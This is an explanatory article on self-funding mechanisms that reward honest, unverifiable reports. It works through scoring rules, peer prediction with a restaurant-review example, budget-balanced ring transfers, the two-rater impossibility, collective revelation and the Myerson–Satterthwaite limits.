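# Self-funding mechanisms that reward honest reports: budget balance versus incentive compatibility

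## Paying for reports that nobody can check

Information elicitation without verification is the problem of getting honest answers from people when the asker cannot check them. Economists and computer scientists try to solve it by designing mechanisms, which are rules that set who reports what and how much each report earns. The aim is for people to earn the most by reporting honestly. A mechanism is self-funding when all the money for rewards comes from the people who take part or those who use their answers.

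A diner might spend ten minutes writing a restaurant review that benefits only strangers deciding where to eat, so too few people may write them. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, call this underprovision. They also note that raters may be dishonest because they prefer to be nice, fear retaliation, or have a stake in the business they rate. Some people do review without pay, and on eBay in 1999 they left feedback after more than half of the transactions in a large sample. But a site that relies on goodwill may still get too few reviews. Paying a flat two dollars per review doesn't reward honesty, because a made-up opinion earns as much as a real one.

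The natural remedy is to pay for accuracy, but the site then needs something to compare a review with, and often it has nothing. Quality may have no objective measure. There may be facts that only customers know, such as how often an appliance breaks down. The outcome may depend on the report itself. For example, an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can always make her own low rating come true. Or the truth may not be known until years after the site has to pay.

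### Scoring a forecast against the event

When the truth eventually comes out, the problem has an old solution. Suppose a weather service pays a forecaster to state the probability of rain tomorrow. An obvious scheme would give her a reason to exaggerate: it pays her p dollars if it rains and 1 − p dollars if it stays dry, where p is the probability she states. If she believes the chance of rain is 70 percent, stating 0.7 earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars on average, while stating certainty earns her 0.70.

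A proper scoring rule is a payment formula without this defect: the forecaster's true belief earns her the highest expected score. The logarithmic rule is the simplest to write down. It pays ln p if it rains and ln(1 − p) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a true belief of 0.7, stating 0.7 now brings −0.61 on average, stating 0.9 brings −0.76, and stating 0.5 brings −0.69. In general a forecaster who believes q and states p expects

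q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it. She therefore does best by stating p = q, whatever q is. The scores are negative because the logarithm of a number below one is negative, and adding a constant to every payment offsets this.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the exact definition. Let S(P, Q) be the average score a forecaster expects when she states P and believes Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, in 1950,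 and he found one based on squared errors. They credit the logarithmic rule to I. J. Good, in 1952, and the first clear statement of the general condition to John McCarthy, in 1956. (Many statisticians, Waghmare and Ziegel among them, write scores as penalties to minimize, which reverses every sign.)

### Scoring one rater against another

No later event will show whether a restaurant review was right, as tomorrow's weather does for a forecast. The simplest way to use other diners' reviews instead is to pay two people who review the same restaurant a dollar each if their reviews match. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game on this principle, in which two players saw the same picture and earned points when their labels matched. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates the weakness of paying for agreement with a picture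 of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognizes the species does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably will not recognize it. She is guessing what most people would say, so she doesn't report what she alone knows.

The same thing happens to a diner who has a bad meal at a good restaurant. In a numerical example from Miller and colleagues, a restaurant is either good (type H) or poor (type L), and everyone starts out thinking the two equally likely. Each diner has a good experience (h) or a bad one (l), and this private observation is called her signal. The probability of a good experience is 0.85 at a type H restaurant and 0.45 at a type L restaurant, so it is 0.65 overall.

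A diner's own meal changes what she expects of the next person's. After a good meal she puts the probability of type H at 0.5 × 0.85 / 0.65 = 0.654. The chance that another diner also has a good meal is then 0.654 × 0.85 + 0.346 × 0.45 = 0.71. After a bad meal she puts the probability of type H at only 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.35 = 0.214, and the chance that another diner has a good meal is 0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 = 0.54. (The working paper prints 0.51 for 0.71 in one place, but its later calculations use the right figure.)

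Even the unlucky diner, then, thinks the next person is more likely to give a good report than a bad one. If the site pays a dollar for agreement, she expects 46 cents for telling the truth and 54 cents for lying, so she reports h. The lucky diner also reports h, which leaves the site with identical ratings that nobody can learn anything from.

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in *Management Science* in 2005, bases payments on a forecast instead of on agreement between reports. A party known as the center collects the reports and computes the payments.

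1. Each rater sends the center a report, h or l, without seeing anyone else's.
2. For each rater the center picks a reference rater, another person who rated the same restaurant.
3. The center treats the rater's report as true and computes, with the arithmetic above, the probability that the reference rater reports h.
4. The center scores that probability with the logarithmic rule, using the reference rater's actual report as the event.

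The rater never has to state a probability, because the center derives one from her report and uses it to calculate her score. In the example, there are only four possible scores.

| Rater's report | Probability assigned to h from the reference rater | Score if the reference rater reports h | Score if the reference rater reports l |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.71 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| l | 0.54 | −0.62 | −0.77 |

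A diner who has had a bad meal believes the reference rater will report h with probability 0.54. If she reports l, she expects 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.77) = −0.69. If she lies and reports h, she expects 0.54 × (−0.34) + 0.46 × (−1.24), or about −0.76 with unrounded beliefs. (Miller and colleagues print −0.75 because they rounded the beliefs first.) Her expected score is therefore 0.07 higher if she reports honestly, and a diner who has had a good meal also does better by reporting honestly.

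| Diner's experience | Payment rule | Expected payment if honest | Expected payment if lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (h) | 1 for agreement | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Good (h) | Logarithmic score | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Bad (l) | 1 for agreement | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Bad (l) | Logarithmic score | −0.69 | −0.76 |

The payment rules have different break-even points. A diner who reports h instead of l gains 0.28 if the reference rater also reports h and loses almost half a point if the reference rater reports l. Reporting h is therefore worthwhile only if the diner thinks the reference rater is at least 63 percent likely to report h. Under payment for agreement, the break-even point is 50 percent. Both beliefs in the example, 54 and 71 percent, are above 50, but only 71 is above 63.

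The argument does not depend on these numbers. If the reference rater is honest, her report is an event to be predicted, like rain. A strictly proper rule gives a rater her best expected score when the center works from her true belief about that event, and the center infers her belief from the signal she reports, so she does best by reporting her true signal. The one condition is that different signals must lead to different beliefs about the reference rater's report, which Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. It would fail if everybody already knew the restaurant's type for certain, because one diner's bad meal would then not change anyone's prediction of the next diner's, and a good report and a bad one would earn the same scores. Miller and colleagues show that outside such cases the condition fails only by numerical coincidence.

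### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee depends on other people's honesty. If every diner reports h regardless of the meal, a diner who does the same scores −0.34 every time and one who reports l scores −0.62, so nobody gains by switching. Universal l is also stable, at −0.77 against −1.24 for switching to h. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) finds the same two uninformative equilibria in a version built on Brier's rule. In the restaurant example, diners also score better under universal h than under honesty, which averages −0.63. The theory shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that raters will settle on it.

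The center must also know the prior probabilities of the types and the chance of a good meal at each, and the raters must hold the same beliefs. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from past ratings. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes object that if people rated honestly in the past without incentives, the mechanism wasn't needed, and if they didn't, the estimates will be misleading. I find no answer to this in the original method. Witkowski and Parkes avoid the problem only by asking each rater for two reports, a forecast before she has the experience and another report afterwards.

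Miller and colleagues suggested letting raters report their own priors along with their signals. Witkowski and Parkes show that this gives raters a strict incentive to be honest only if they commit to their priors before the experience they are rating.

A diner who dislikes gambles may also shade her report to avoid the −1.24. Miller and colleagues propose paying her in lottery tickets, so that her score sets her chance of winning a fixed prize. If she maximizes expected utility, she then wants the highest chance she can get, however cautious she is about money.

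Most raters will not check this mathematics, and Miller and colleagues expected that sites would need outside experts to vouch for it. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for unverifiable reports, considers their complexity the main obstacle. Incentives do not work on respondents who cannot see how their reports determine their rewards. The evidence that these mechanisms make people more truthful is sparse and weak, and Lehmann does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business.

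That gives the simpler rule of paying for agreement some appeal. It works when a rater who receives any given signal thinks others most likely received the same one. In an example that Witkowski and Parkes use, a rater with a good experience expects another rater to have a good one with probability 0.76, and a rater with a bad experience expects another rater to have a bad one with probability 0.66, so paying for matching reports would reward honesty.

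But experience comes in degrees. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, model it as a number that raters must report as "high" or "low". If the site asks for "high" above 0.1, where the average experience is 0, a rater at 0.11 thinks there is only a 48 percent chance that her peer is above the line, so she reports "low". As raters like her switch to "low", the effective line rises, raters just above the new line have the same reason to switch, and in the end everyone reports "low". Frongillo and colleagues find that more elaborate mechanisms resist this drift better, though the site often cannot choose where the line settles.

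### What the terms mean

A mechanism is incentive compatible when honest reporting is each participant's best choice. The chapter *Mechanism Design*, from a Duke University course, distinguishes two strengths of this property. Under dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, honesty is best whatever the others report, as it is for the rain forecaster, whose score does not depend on other people's forecasts. Under Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility, honesty is best for someone who does not yet know the others' information and expects them to be honest, like the diner under peer prediction. For unverifiable reports, "incentive compatible" usually means the Bayes–Nash property. Either property is strict when honesty earns more than any lie. A flat fee is only weakly incentive compatible, because it pays the same for a lie as for the truth.

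Budget balance concerns the sum of all payments to and from participants. A mechanism is budget balanced ex post if the sum is zero for every possible set of reports, as when friends settle a bet among themselves. It is budget balanced ex ante if the sum is zero on average, as with a raffle whose ticket sales fall short of the prize in some months and exceed it in others. Under weak budget balance, the center may end up with money but never pays any in, like a poker room that keeps a cut of each pot.

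Voluntary participation, or individual rationality, means that no participant expects to lose by joining. The requirement gets stricter as the participant learns more. Ex ante, a diner must not expect a loss when she signs up, before eating. Interim, she must not expect a loss after her own meal, even if it was bad. Ex post, she must not lose under any combination of reports, so she has no reason to walk away after seeing the result.

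Self-funding is a looser requirement than budget balance. A guidebook that pays its reviewers from sales of the book is self-funding, even though the payments to reviewers do not sum to zero, while a site that pays them with an investor's money is not. A mechanism whose payments among the raters balance ex post is self-funding, but one that balances only ex ante needs someone to cover the months when it pays out more than it takes in.

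### Constants, scale factors and the budget

The center can multiply every score by the same positive number α and add the same number k to every payment. After a bad meal the honest diner then expects −0.69α + k and the liar expects −0.76α + k. The honest diner still expects 0.07α more, whatever k is. A larger α widens this gap, which helps when reviewing takes effort or a restaurant owner offers a bribe.

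Raters will participate only if the constant k is large enough. With α = 1 and no cost of reviewing, an honest diner averages −0.63 over good and bad meals, so k = 0.64 is enough for ex ante participation. After a bad meal she expects −0.69, so interim participation takes k = 0.70. The worst possible score is −1.24, so ex post participation takes k = 1.25. At that level no rater ever pays anything, and the center pays out about 0.62 per review on average, which has to come from someone other than the raters.

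A smaller constant can stop the outflow on average. Suppose two diners serve as each other's reference raters and k = 0.632, the amount that makes the average payment zero. Before the constant is added, their two scores sum to −0.68 if both report h, −1.87 if they disagree and −1.53 if both report l (working from unrounded scores). With the constant, the center pays out 0.58 in total when both report h, takes in 0.60 when they disagree and takes in 0.27 when both report l. The mechanism is therefore balanced ex ante but not ex post. A diner with a bad meal also expects to lose 0.06, so interim participation fails. No other constant achieves ex post balance, because one number cannot cancel three different sums. Changing α scales all three sums by the same proportion, so they remain unequal.

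The center could instead wait for the reports and split the shortfall between the two diners by subtracting the average of their scores from each. Payments would then always sum to zero. Two diners who agreed would get nothing, and if they disagreed, the one who reported l would collect 0.31 from the one who reported h. Any diner who had a good meal and faced an honest partner would expect −0.09 from telling the truth and +0.22 from reporting l, so she would lie.

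The averaging weakens the incentive to report honestly because each diner's own report changes the amount the center subtracts from her payment. An adjustment that does not depend on her report would leave the incentive intact, even if it varied from case to case. Waghmare and Ziegel state that a proper scoring rule stays proper when any function of the outcome is added to it. A center that wants exact balance therefore has to base each rater's adjustment on other people's reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) did this in the first version of their paper by charging each rater's payment to someone other than the person whose report she predicts.

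## How raters can pay one another without spoiling honesty

Charging a rater any amount that her own report cannot change leaves her incentive to be honest intact, because she pays the same whether she tells the truth or lies. For the budget to balance ex post, the charges must add up to the total of the raters' base scores (their peer-prediction scores before any adjustment), whatever the raters report.

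### Why subtracting the average fails

The obvious way to fund the payments is to charge each rater the group's average score. This gave the two diners a reason to lie, but it works well for forecasts of a public event. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) pay each forecaster her own score minus the average score of the others, so better forecasters collect from worse ones. A forecaster cannot change the weather by misstating the chance of rain, so she cannot change the others' scores or the charge based on them.

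Diners are in a different position because one diner's report is the event another diner forecasts, and adding a third diner does not solve the problem. If the center scores diner 1 on diner 2's report, diner 2 on diner 3's, and diner 3 on diner 1's, then subtracts the average score from each, diner 3 keeps two-thirds of her own score and pays a third of each of the other two. Diner 2's score depends on diner 3's report, so that report affects how much diner 3 pays.

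Suppose diner 3 had a good meal and expects the others to be honest. If she reports l instead of h, her expected score falls by 0.065, which lowers her expected payment by 0.043 after the averaging. But the lie also cuts diner 2's expected score by 0.684, which raises diner 3's expected payment by 0.228, so she gains 0.185 by lying. The second effect is much larger because her lie only moves the forecast made in her name from 0.71 to 0.54, while it reverses the event that diner 2 has to predict.

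Kosenok and Severinov (2008), in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, describe the same temptation in general terms. An agent who has to take the other side of another agent's bet has a reason to "rig the lottery" by misreporting, so that the other's truthful report looks false and the other has to pay her.

The temptation to lie weakens as the group grows, because each rater pays a smaller share of her neighbor's score. With the restaurant's numbers, a diner still gains by lying in a circle of eleven, but in a circle of twelve honesty earns her 0.002 more. Averaging might work for a large site, but the site would have to know the probabilities well to be sure, and an exact solution needs only three raters.

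### The ring

Miller and colleagues separate the person who funds a score from the people who determine it. Write S(i) for rater i's base score and r(i) for her reference rater, and let the center assign to each rater i another rater, b(i), whose score she settles. Her net transfer is

T(i) = S(i) − S(b(i)).

The center must assign raters so that rater i does not settle her own score (b(i) ≠ i) and is not the reference rater for the score she settles (r(b(i)) ≠ i). S(b(i)) depends only on the reports of b(i) and b(i)'s reference rater, so these conditions prevent rater i's report from affecting it. The center also assigns exactly one other rater to settle each score. Each S then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the transfers sum to zero whatever the raters report.

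Rater i, the rater whose score she settles and that rater's reference rater have to be three different people, so the method needs at least three raters. With exactly three, the conditions leave no choice. Rater 1 cannot settle her own score, nor that of rater 3, whom the center scores on rater 1's report, so she settles rater 2's. In the same way rater 2 settles rater 3's score and rater 3 settles rater 1's. If the three report h, h and l, the scores from the restaurant example give these transfers:

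| Rater | Her report | Reference rater's report | Base score | Score she settles | Net transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h | h (rater 2) | −0.34 | −1.24 (rater 2) | +0.90 |
| 2 | h | l (rater 3) | −1.24 | −0.62 (rater 3) | −0.62 |
| 3 | l | h (rater 1) | −0.62 | −0.34 (rater 1) | −0.28 |

Logarithmic scores are negative, so a rater who settles another rater's score collects that rater's penalty. Rater 1 collects 1.24 from rater 2 and pays 0.34 to rater 3. When all three agree, their penalties are equal and each rater's net payment is zero.

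Raters have the same incentive to be honest after the center balances the budget. A rater who had a bad meal and believes the others will be honest expects to gain 0.02 by reporting l and lose 0.05 by reporting h. After a good meal, she expects to lose 0.01 by reporting h and 0.07 by reporting l. The gaps, 0.069 and 0.065, are the same as before.

Payments in the ring depend a good deal on luck. Raters 1 and 2 made the same report, yet one gained 0.90 and the other lost 0.62, only because of where they sat in the circle. An older construction avoids this. It comes from economists who study public decisions, such as how large a bridge to build when only the citizens know what it is worth to them. In d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2003), *Correlation, independence, and Bayesian incentives*, every two neighbors in a circle bet on everyone else's reports. The center infers from each neighbor's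 report how likely she thought the others' reports were, scores both neighbors with the logarithmic rule, and pays each her own score minus the other's. Neither neighbor's report is among the events they bet on, so neither can affect the other's score.

In a circle of three diners, each pair bets on the third. Each diner is in two bets, so halving the stakes gives her the same incentive as the ring does.

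| Reports of raters 1, 2 and 3 | Net transfers in the ring | Net transfers from bets between pairs, at half stakes |
|---|---|---|
| h, h, l | +0.90, −0.62, −0.28 | +0.14, +0.14, −0.28 |
| h, l, l | −0.48, −0.14, +0.62 | −0.48, +0.24, +0.24 |
| All the same | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Raters who report the same thing now earn the same amount, and the largest possible loss falls from 0.62 to 0.48.

d'Aspremont and colleagues use these bets to prove a general result. With at least three agents, each of whom can have at least two different signals, there are balanced transfers that make honesty strictly best for nearly every joint distribution of the signals. "Nearly every" has a technical meaning: wherever the construction fails, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities makes it work. It does fail when two different signals lead an agent to the same beliefs about everyone else, since no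 bet on the others' reports can then tell the two signals apart. Where it works, the center can multiply the transfers by any positive number, and a large enough number outweighs whatever other reason an agent has to lie, such as wanting a bigger bridge near her house.

These results are about Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility. If honesty has to be best whatever the others report, exact balance is generally impossible, as d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004) recall in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*. Balance on average, by contrast, requires no condition on beliefs. The same paper shows that the center can balance the budget of every Bayes–Nash incentive-compatible mechanism, whatever its purpose, if and only if it can collect any total from the agents, varying in any way with their reports, without giving anyone a reason to lie.

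### When raters report one after another

Review sites usually publish reviews as they arrive, so later raters can learn from earlier ones. Miller and colleagues adapt the mechanism to this case. The center scores each rater on the next rater's report, and the rater after that pays the score. For example, rater 5's score depends on the reports of raters 1 to 6, and rater 7 pays it. Rater 7 has not yet reported when the center computes the score, so she cannot affect it.

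The earlier reports matter because the center updates its beliefs about the restaurant after each one. At the start, a report of h implies a 0.71 chance that the next diner also reports h. Once rater 1 has reported h, the chance that the next diner reports h is 0.76 if rater 2 reports h and 0.59 if rater 2 reports l.

Raters 1 and 2 don't settle anyone's score, so they would pay a penalty without collecting one. The center can compensate them with a one-time payment and recover the money through a small fee on later raters. Apart from that, only the latest two scores are unsettled at any moment, so the budget stays nearly balanced no matter how many raters join.

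Publishing reports can weaken later raters' incentive to be honest. In the restaurant example, suppose ten diners in a row have reported good meals and the eleventh has a bad one. Everybody is already almost sure that the restaurant is type H, so her bad meal barely changes what she expects diner 12 to report. Her reward for honesty drops from 0.069 to about 0.00002, and the center would have to multiply the payments by several thousand to restore it.

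A finite line of raters has a worse problem, because nobody reports after the last rater. The center has nothing to score her on, so she has no reason to tell the truth. The rater before her then can't count on an honest reference report and has no reason to be honest either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier rater. If reporting takes effort, the last rater may not report at all.

Miller and colleagues stop the unraveling by scoring the last few raters in a ring. With ten raters, the center scores rater 8 against rater 9, rater 9 against rater 10 and rater 10 against rater 8, and keeps all three reports secret until the last one is in. It can also divide all the raters into rings, such as raters 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. The raters in each ring pay one another's scores, so the budget balances exactly, and they can read the reports from earlier rings.

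They also sketch a single chain in which the center hides only the reports of raters 1 and 8 until everyone has reported. It scores raters 9 and 10 against rater 1's report and every other rater against the report of the rater two places later, and each rater pays the score of the one before her. In the 2004 manuscript, rater 1 pays rater 10's score, which cannot be right, because rater 1's own report decides that score. The chain works if rater 8 pays rater 10's score instead and rater 1 pays rater 7's. Rater 10 has not seen rater 8's report, and the center does not use it to score rater 10, so rater 8 cannot influence how much she pays rater 10.

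A more recent answer to the problem of the last rater is to end the sequence at random. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, 2023) proposes a market in which participants state their forecasts in turn, and after each forecast the market closes with some probability. The center pays all but a few participants according to how well their forecasts match the final one. The final forecaster has seen every earlier forecast, so she knows more than the others, and her forecast can substitute for an outcome that nobody can observe. Srinivasan shows that it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly.

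### Why two raters cannot do it

With two raters, each is the other's reference rater, so each would have to pay a score that her own report affects. A short proof shows that no exactly balanced payment formula between two people can make honesty strictly best for both.

Suppose rater 2 pays rater 1 an amount t that depends on both reports. Let V be the average of t when both are honest.

1. Rater 1 ignores her meal and reports a random draw from the prior, which means h with probability 0.65 in the restaurant example. Rater 2 stays honest. The two reports are now independent of each other, and each still has its usual frequencies. Call the average of t in this situation W. Rater 1's random report is sometimes false, and if honesty is strictly best, false reports cost her money. So W is less than V.
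2. Now rater 2 reports a random draw and rater 1 stays honest. The reports are again independent, with the same frequencies, so the average of t is again W. Rater 2 receives −W on average, where honesty would have brought her −V. If honesty is strictly best for her too, −W is less than −V, so W is greater than V.

W cannot be both less and greater than V. The argument holds for any scoring rule and any number of possible signals, however closely the signals are related. It also holds if an outsider adds a fixed sum, because a constant changes neither comparison.

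Suppose the center requires only that no lie pay better than the truth. The same two steps then show that W equals V. No single lie can bring a gain, and random lying costs nothing on average, so every lie must cost nothing. In the restaurant example, this means the payment t must be a flat fee that one diner pays the other. Let x be what rater 1 gains by reporting h instead of l when rater 2 reports h, and let y be her gain when rater 2 reports l. Since lying brings neither gain nor loss, 0.71x + 0.29y = 0 after a good meal and 0.54x + 0.46y = 0 after a bad one. The only solution is x = y = 0, so rater 1's report has no effect on t. By the same reasoning, neither does rater 2's.

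This is a known property of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends a move to each player, and no player gains by disobeying. Viossat's *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria* shows that in two-player zero-sum games, a player also loses nothing by disobeying, as long as they switch to a move used in some correlated equilibrium. For raters, the signal corresponds to the recommendation, and reporting it honestly corresponds to obeying.

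Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions*, apply this to a decision-maker who hears two opposed sides and cannot pay either of them. In their example, each of two lobbies knows the quality of its own project, on a scale from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely, but nothing about the other's. The politician picks the project with the higher reported quality, unless the two reports differ by more than one half, and then picks the lower one. Whatever a lobby reports, its chance of winning is one half, so it may as well tell the truth, and the politician picks the better project 75 percent of the time.

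This rule requires the two lobbies' information to be unrelated. Kattwinkel and colleagues find that when each side's signal reveals enough about what the other side knows, the only mechanisms that keep reports honest are those that ignore them. This is a problem for two raters of one restaurant, because peer prediction works only when their signals are related.

With a third rater, the center can tell who might be lying. With only two, as in the proof, random reporting produces the same pattern of reports whichever rater does it, and balanced payments make a fine on one a reward to the other. Suppose instead that three diners report, and that any two honest diners agree 62.5 percent of the time. If diner 1 reports at random, she agrees with each of the others only 54.5 percent of the time, while diners 2 and 3 still agree 62.5 percent of the time. The center can therefore set the payments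 so that diner 1 loses money on average and the honest diners receive it.

Kosenok and Severinov make this idea exact with a condition they call Identifiability. For any pattern of reports other than the honest one, some agent must have a report that she could not have made fit the pattern by lying alone. The center can then pay that agent without rewarding a liar. With three or more agents, almost all probability distributions meet the condition, except when there are three agents with two possible signals each, where 87.5 percent do. The three diners who report h or l are an example of this case, and the restaurant's probabilities meet the condition. With two agents, only independent signals meet it. Together with a second condition on beliefs, Identifiability also allows voluntary participation.

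Two raters can still balance their payments without spoiling honesty if someone with nothing to report joins them. With a constant of 0.632, the payments to two diners balanced on average, and the center absorbed the surplus or shortfall each time. A reader of the reviews could take the center's place. She would break even on average and would have no report to distort. d'Aspremont and colleagues use this device in general, with an agent who has no private information absorbing any imbalance.

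### Balancing the budget of other mechanisms

The ring suits a mechanism that scores each rater based on one other person, but some mechanisms need several other people. One is collective revelation, which Goel, Reeves and Pennock (2009) introduce in *Collective Revelation* for participants who have seen different amounts of evidence.

Suppose the center wants to estimate the share of men among a university's students. Every participant has met some students, but nobody else knows how many. Each gives an estimate, and then says what she would estimate if she met one more student and he was a man. A participant who has met few students will usually change her estimate more than one who has met many. If everyone began by thinking all shares equally likely, a participant who has met s men among n students should estimate (s + 1)/(n + 2), and the center can calculate s and n from her two answers.

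| Participant | Estimate | Estimate after one more man | Evidence the center infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.667 | 2 men among 3 students |
| B | 0.250 | 0.268 | 9 men among 38 students |
| C | 0.500 | 0.600 | 1 man among 2 students |

A plain average of the three estimates is 0.45, but the center pools the evidence, 12 men among 43 students, and gets 13/45, or 0.29. Goel and colleagues show that in the honest equilibrium the center always reaches the estimate the participants would have reached by sharing everything they had seen.

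To reward honesty, the center uses each participant's answers to predict what the others have seen, then scores that prediction against the evidence it infers from the others' answers. Goel and colleagues prove that a score based on a single yes-or-no observation can reveal a participant's average belief but not how sure she is of it, so the center has to score her on at least two. Because each participant may have met only one student, those two observations may have to come from two other people, so the mechanism needs at least three participants.

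It also shares a weakness with peer prediction, since the center must know everyone's initial beliefs. In addition, the participants' evidence must not overlap. If Alice and Bob each see two of three coins and both report one head and one tail, the center cannot tell whether the three coins show two heads or two tails.

Subtracting the average reward would ruin this mechanism for the same reason it ruins peer prediction. Goel and colleagues solve the problem with a general technique (their Theorem 3.2), in which the center compares a player's score only with the scores of people who did not help determine it.

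1. Place the n players in a circle and choose a group size k.
2. Player i plays the mechanism in a group with the k − 1 players who follow her. Call her reward there U(i). Past player n, the count starts again at player 1.
3. From U(i), subtract the average of the rewards of those same k − 1 players, each of which the center computes in that player's own group.
4. Add C/n, where C is a constant the center chooses in advance.

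In symbols, player i receives

C/n + U(i) − [U(i+1) + … + U(i+k−1)] / (k − 1).

With five players and groups of three, the groups overlap like this:

| Player | Group that determines her reward | Rewards whose average the center subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | Those of players 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | Those of players 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | Those of players 4 and 5 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 1 | Those of players 5 and 1 |
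| 5 | 5, 1, 2 | Those of players 1 and 2 |

Player 1 pays part of the rewards of players 2 and 3. Player 2's group is players 2, 3 and 4, and player 3's group is players 3, 4 and 5. Player 1 is in neither group, so she cannot change those rewards. The same holds for every player around the circle.

The payments sum to C whatever the players report. Each U appears once with a plus sign, in its owner's payment, and with a minus sign and weight 1/(k − 1) in the payments of the k − 1 players just before her. Those deductions add up to one U, so everything cancels except n shares of C/n. If C is zero, the budget balances ex post.

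The group size k is limited because the groups whose rewards player i helps to pay stretch from player i + 1 to player i + 2(k − 1), and they must end before the circle comes back to player i. This requires 2(k − 1) < n, or k < n/2 + 1. Groups of two therefore need at least three players, groups of three need five and groups of four need seven. With k = 2 and C = 0, the formula becomes U(i) − U(i+1), which is the ring that Miller and colleagues use.

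Collective revelation therefore balances with five players for yes-or-no questions. Groups of three don't work with four players, because player 3's group would be 3, 4 and 1, and player 1 helps to pay player 3's reward. Goel and colleagues instead split four players into two pairs, A with B and C with D. The center scores A and B on what C and D report, then pays A her own score minus B's and pays B the reverse. It treats C and D in the same way, using the reports of A and B. Everyone is scored on two other people, as the mechanism requires, and nobody can affect the score that the center subtracts from hers. When the evidence consists of measurements that follow a normal distribution with a known spread, the basic mechanism needs only two players, so three are enough to balance it.

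The theorem applies to any mechanism that is still well defined for k players and in which honesty is an equilibrium in every group of k players. Goel and colleagues mention the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004. In that method, respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer.

Under the theorem, an outside sponsor can use the constant C to fix the total payment in advance, whereas under plain peer prediction the center's total cost depends on what the raters report. If the sponsor offers 100 dollars, it pays exactly that amount, and the reports affect only each rater's share.

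## What balanced payments cannot cover

With three or more raters, honest reporting and exact budget balance are compatible. They conflict when reviewing takes effort and raters can choose not to participate.

Suppose ten diners each put in effort worth two dollars and settle one another's scores in a ring. Their payments sum to zero whatever they report, so together they end up 20 dollars worse off than if none of them had joined. In general, n raters who each bear a cost c lose nc between them. If they agree on the probabilities, their expected payments also sum to zero, so at least one of them must expect to lose c or more. No payment formula gets around this, because a formula only moves money from one rater to another. (Raters who disagree about the odds can all expect to win, as people who bet against each other do.)

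Outsiders can supply the missing money, or the raters may value the result. If the finished guide is worth three dollars to each of the ten diners, each has a net gain of one dollar on average. But those three dollars give a diner a reason to join only if she would lose them by staying away. If the site publishes the guide for everyone, she can skip the work and read the other nine reviews.

### What the classical mechanisms give up

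Economists found this conflict long before review sites existed, in problems where people have both private information about a decision and a stake in it. In the simplest case, a seller owns a guitar that a buyer may want. Each knows only what it is worth to them, and a sale is efficient whenever the guitar is worth more to the buyer.

A center can make honesty best for a buyer and a seller, whatever the other reports, by charging the buyer the seller's stated value and paying the seller the buyer's. Neither can improve their own price by lying. But if the seller states 40 dollars and the buyer 60, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 60 and the center is 20 dollars short. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if a mechanism always picks the efficient outcome, essentially only this kind of formula makes honesty best in this strong sense. It pays each person the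 others' stated benefit, adjusted by an amount that her own report cannot change. In general, no such adjustment balances the budget. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet mention an exception for preferences of a special quadratic form, and a result of Green and Laffont that the expected imbalance may become negligible when many people choose between two options.

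If raters have no stake in the outcome, even an unlimited budget cannot make honesty strictly best regardless of what others report. Once the other reports are fixed, a diner earns the same amount for a given report whether her meal was good or bad, so her best report cannot depend on the meal.

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet recover budget balance by asking only for Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility. Their solution is now known as the expected-externality mechanism. Each person receives the average effect that her report has on everyone else, and the others fund that payment. The amount depends on her report alone, so the people who fund it cannot influence it. When people's private information is unrelated, honesty is an equilibrium, the outcome is efficient and the budget balances ex post. Interim participation is what gets lost. Suppose the guitar's value to each party is equally likely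 to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. A buyer who knows that he has no use for it still expects to pay 33 dollars, and he would rather not take part.

A lump sum from the seller could reduce his loss, but no rearrangement of payments fully solves the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when the two ranges of values overlap and every value in them is possible, no mechanism with an honest equilibrium can always trade efficiently, do without outside money and leave both sides willing to take part once they know their own values. They also calculated the smallest subsidy that would make this possible. For the guitar it is 16.67 dollars, equal to the whole average gain from trading. Without a subsidy, the two do best by trading only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25 dollars, which preserves 84 percent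 of the possible gain.

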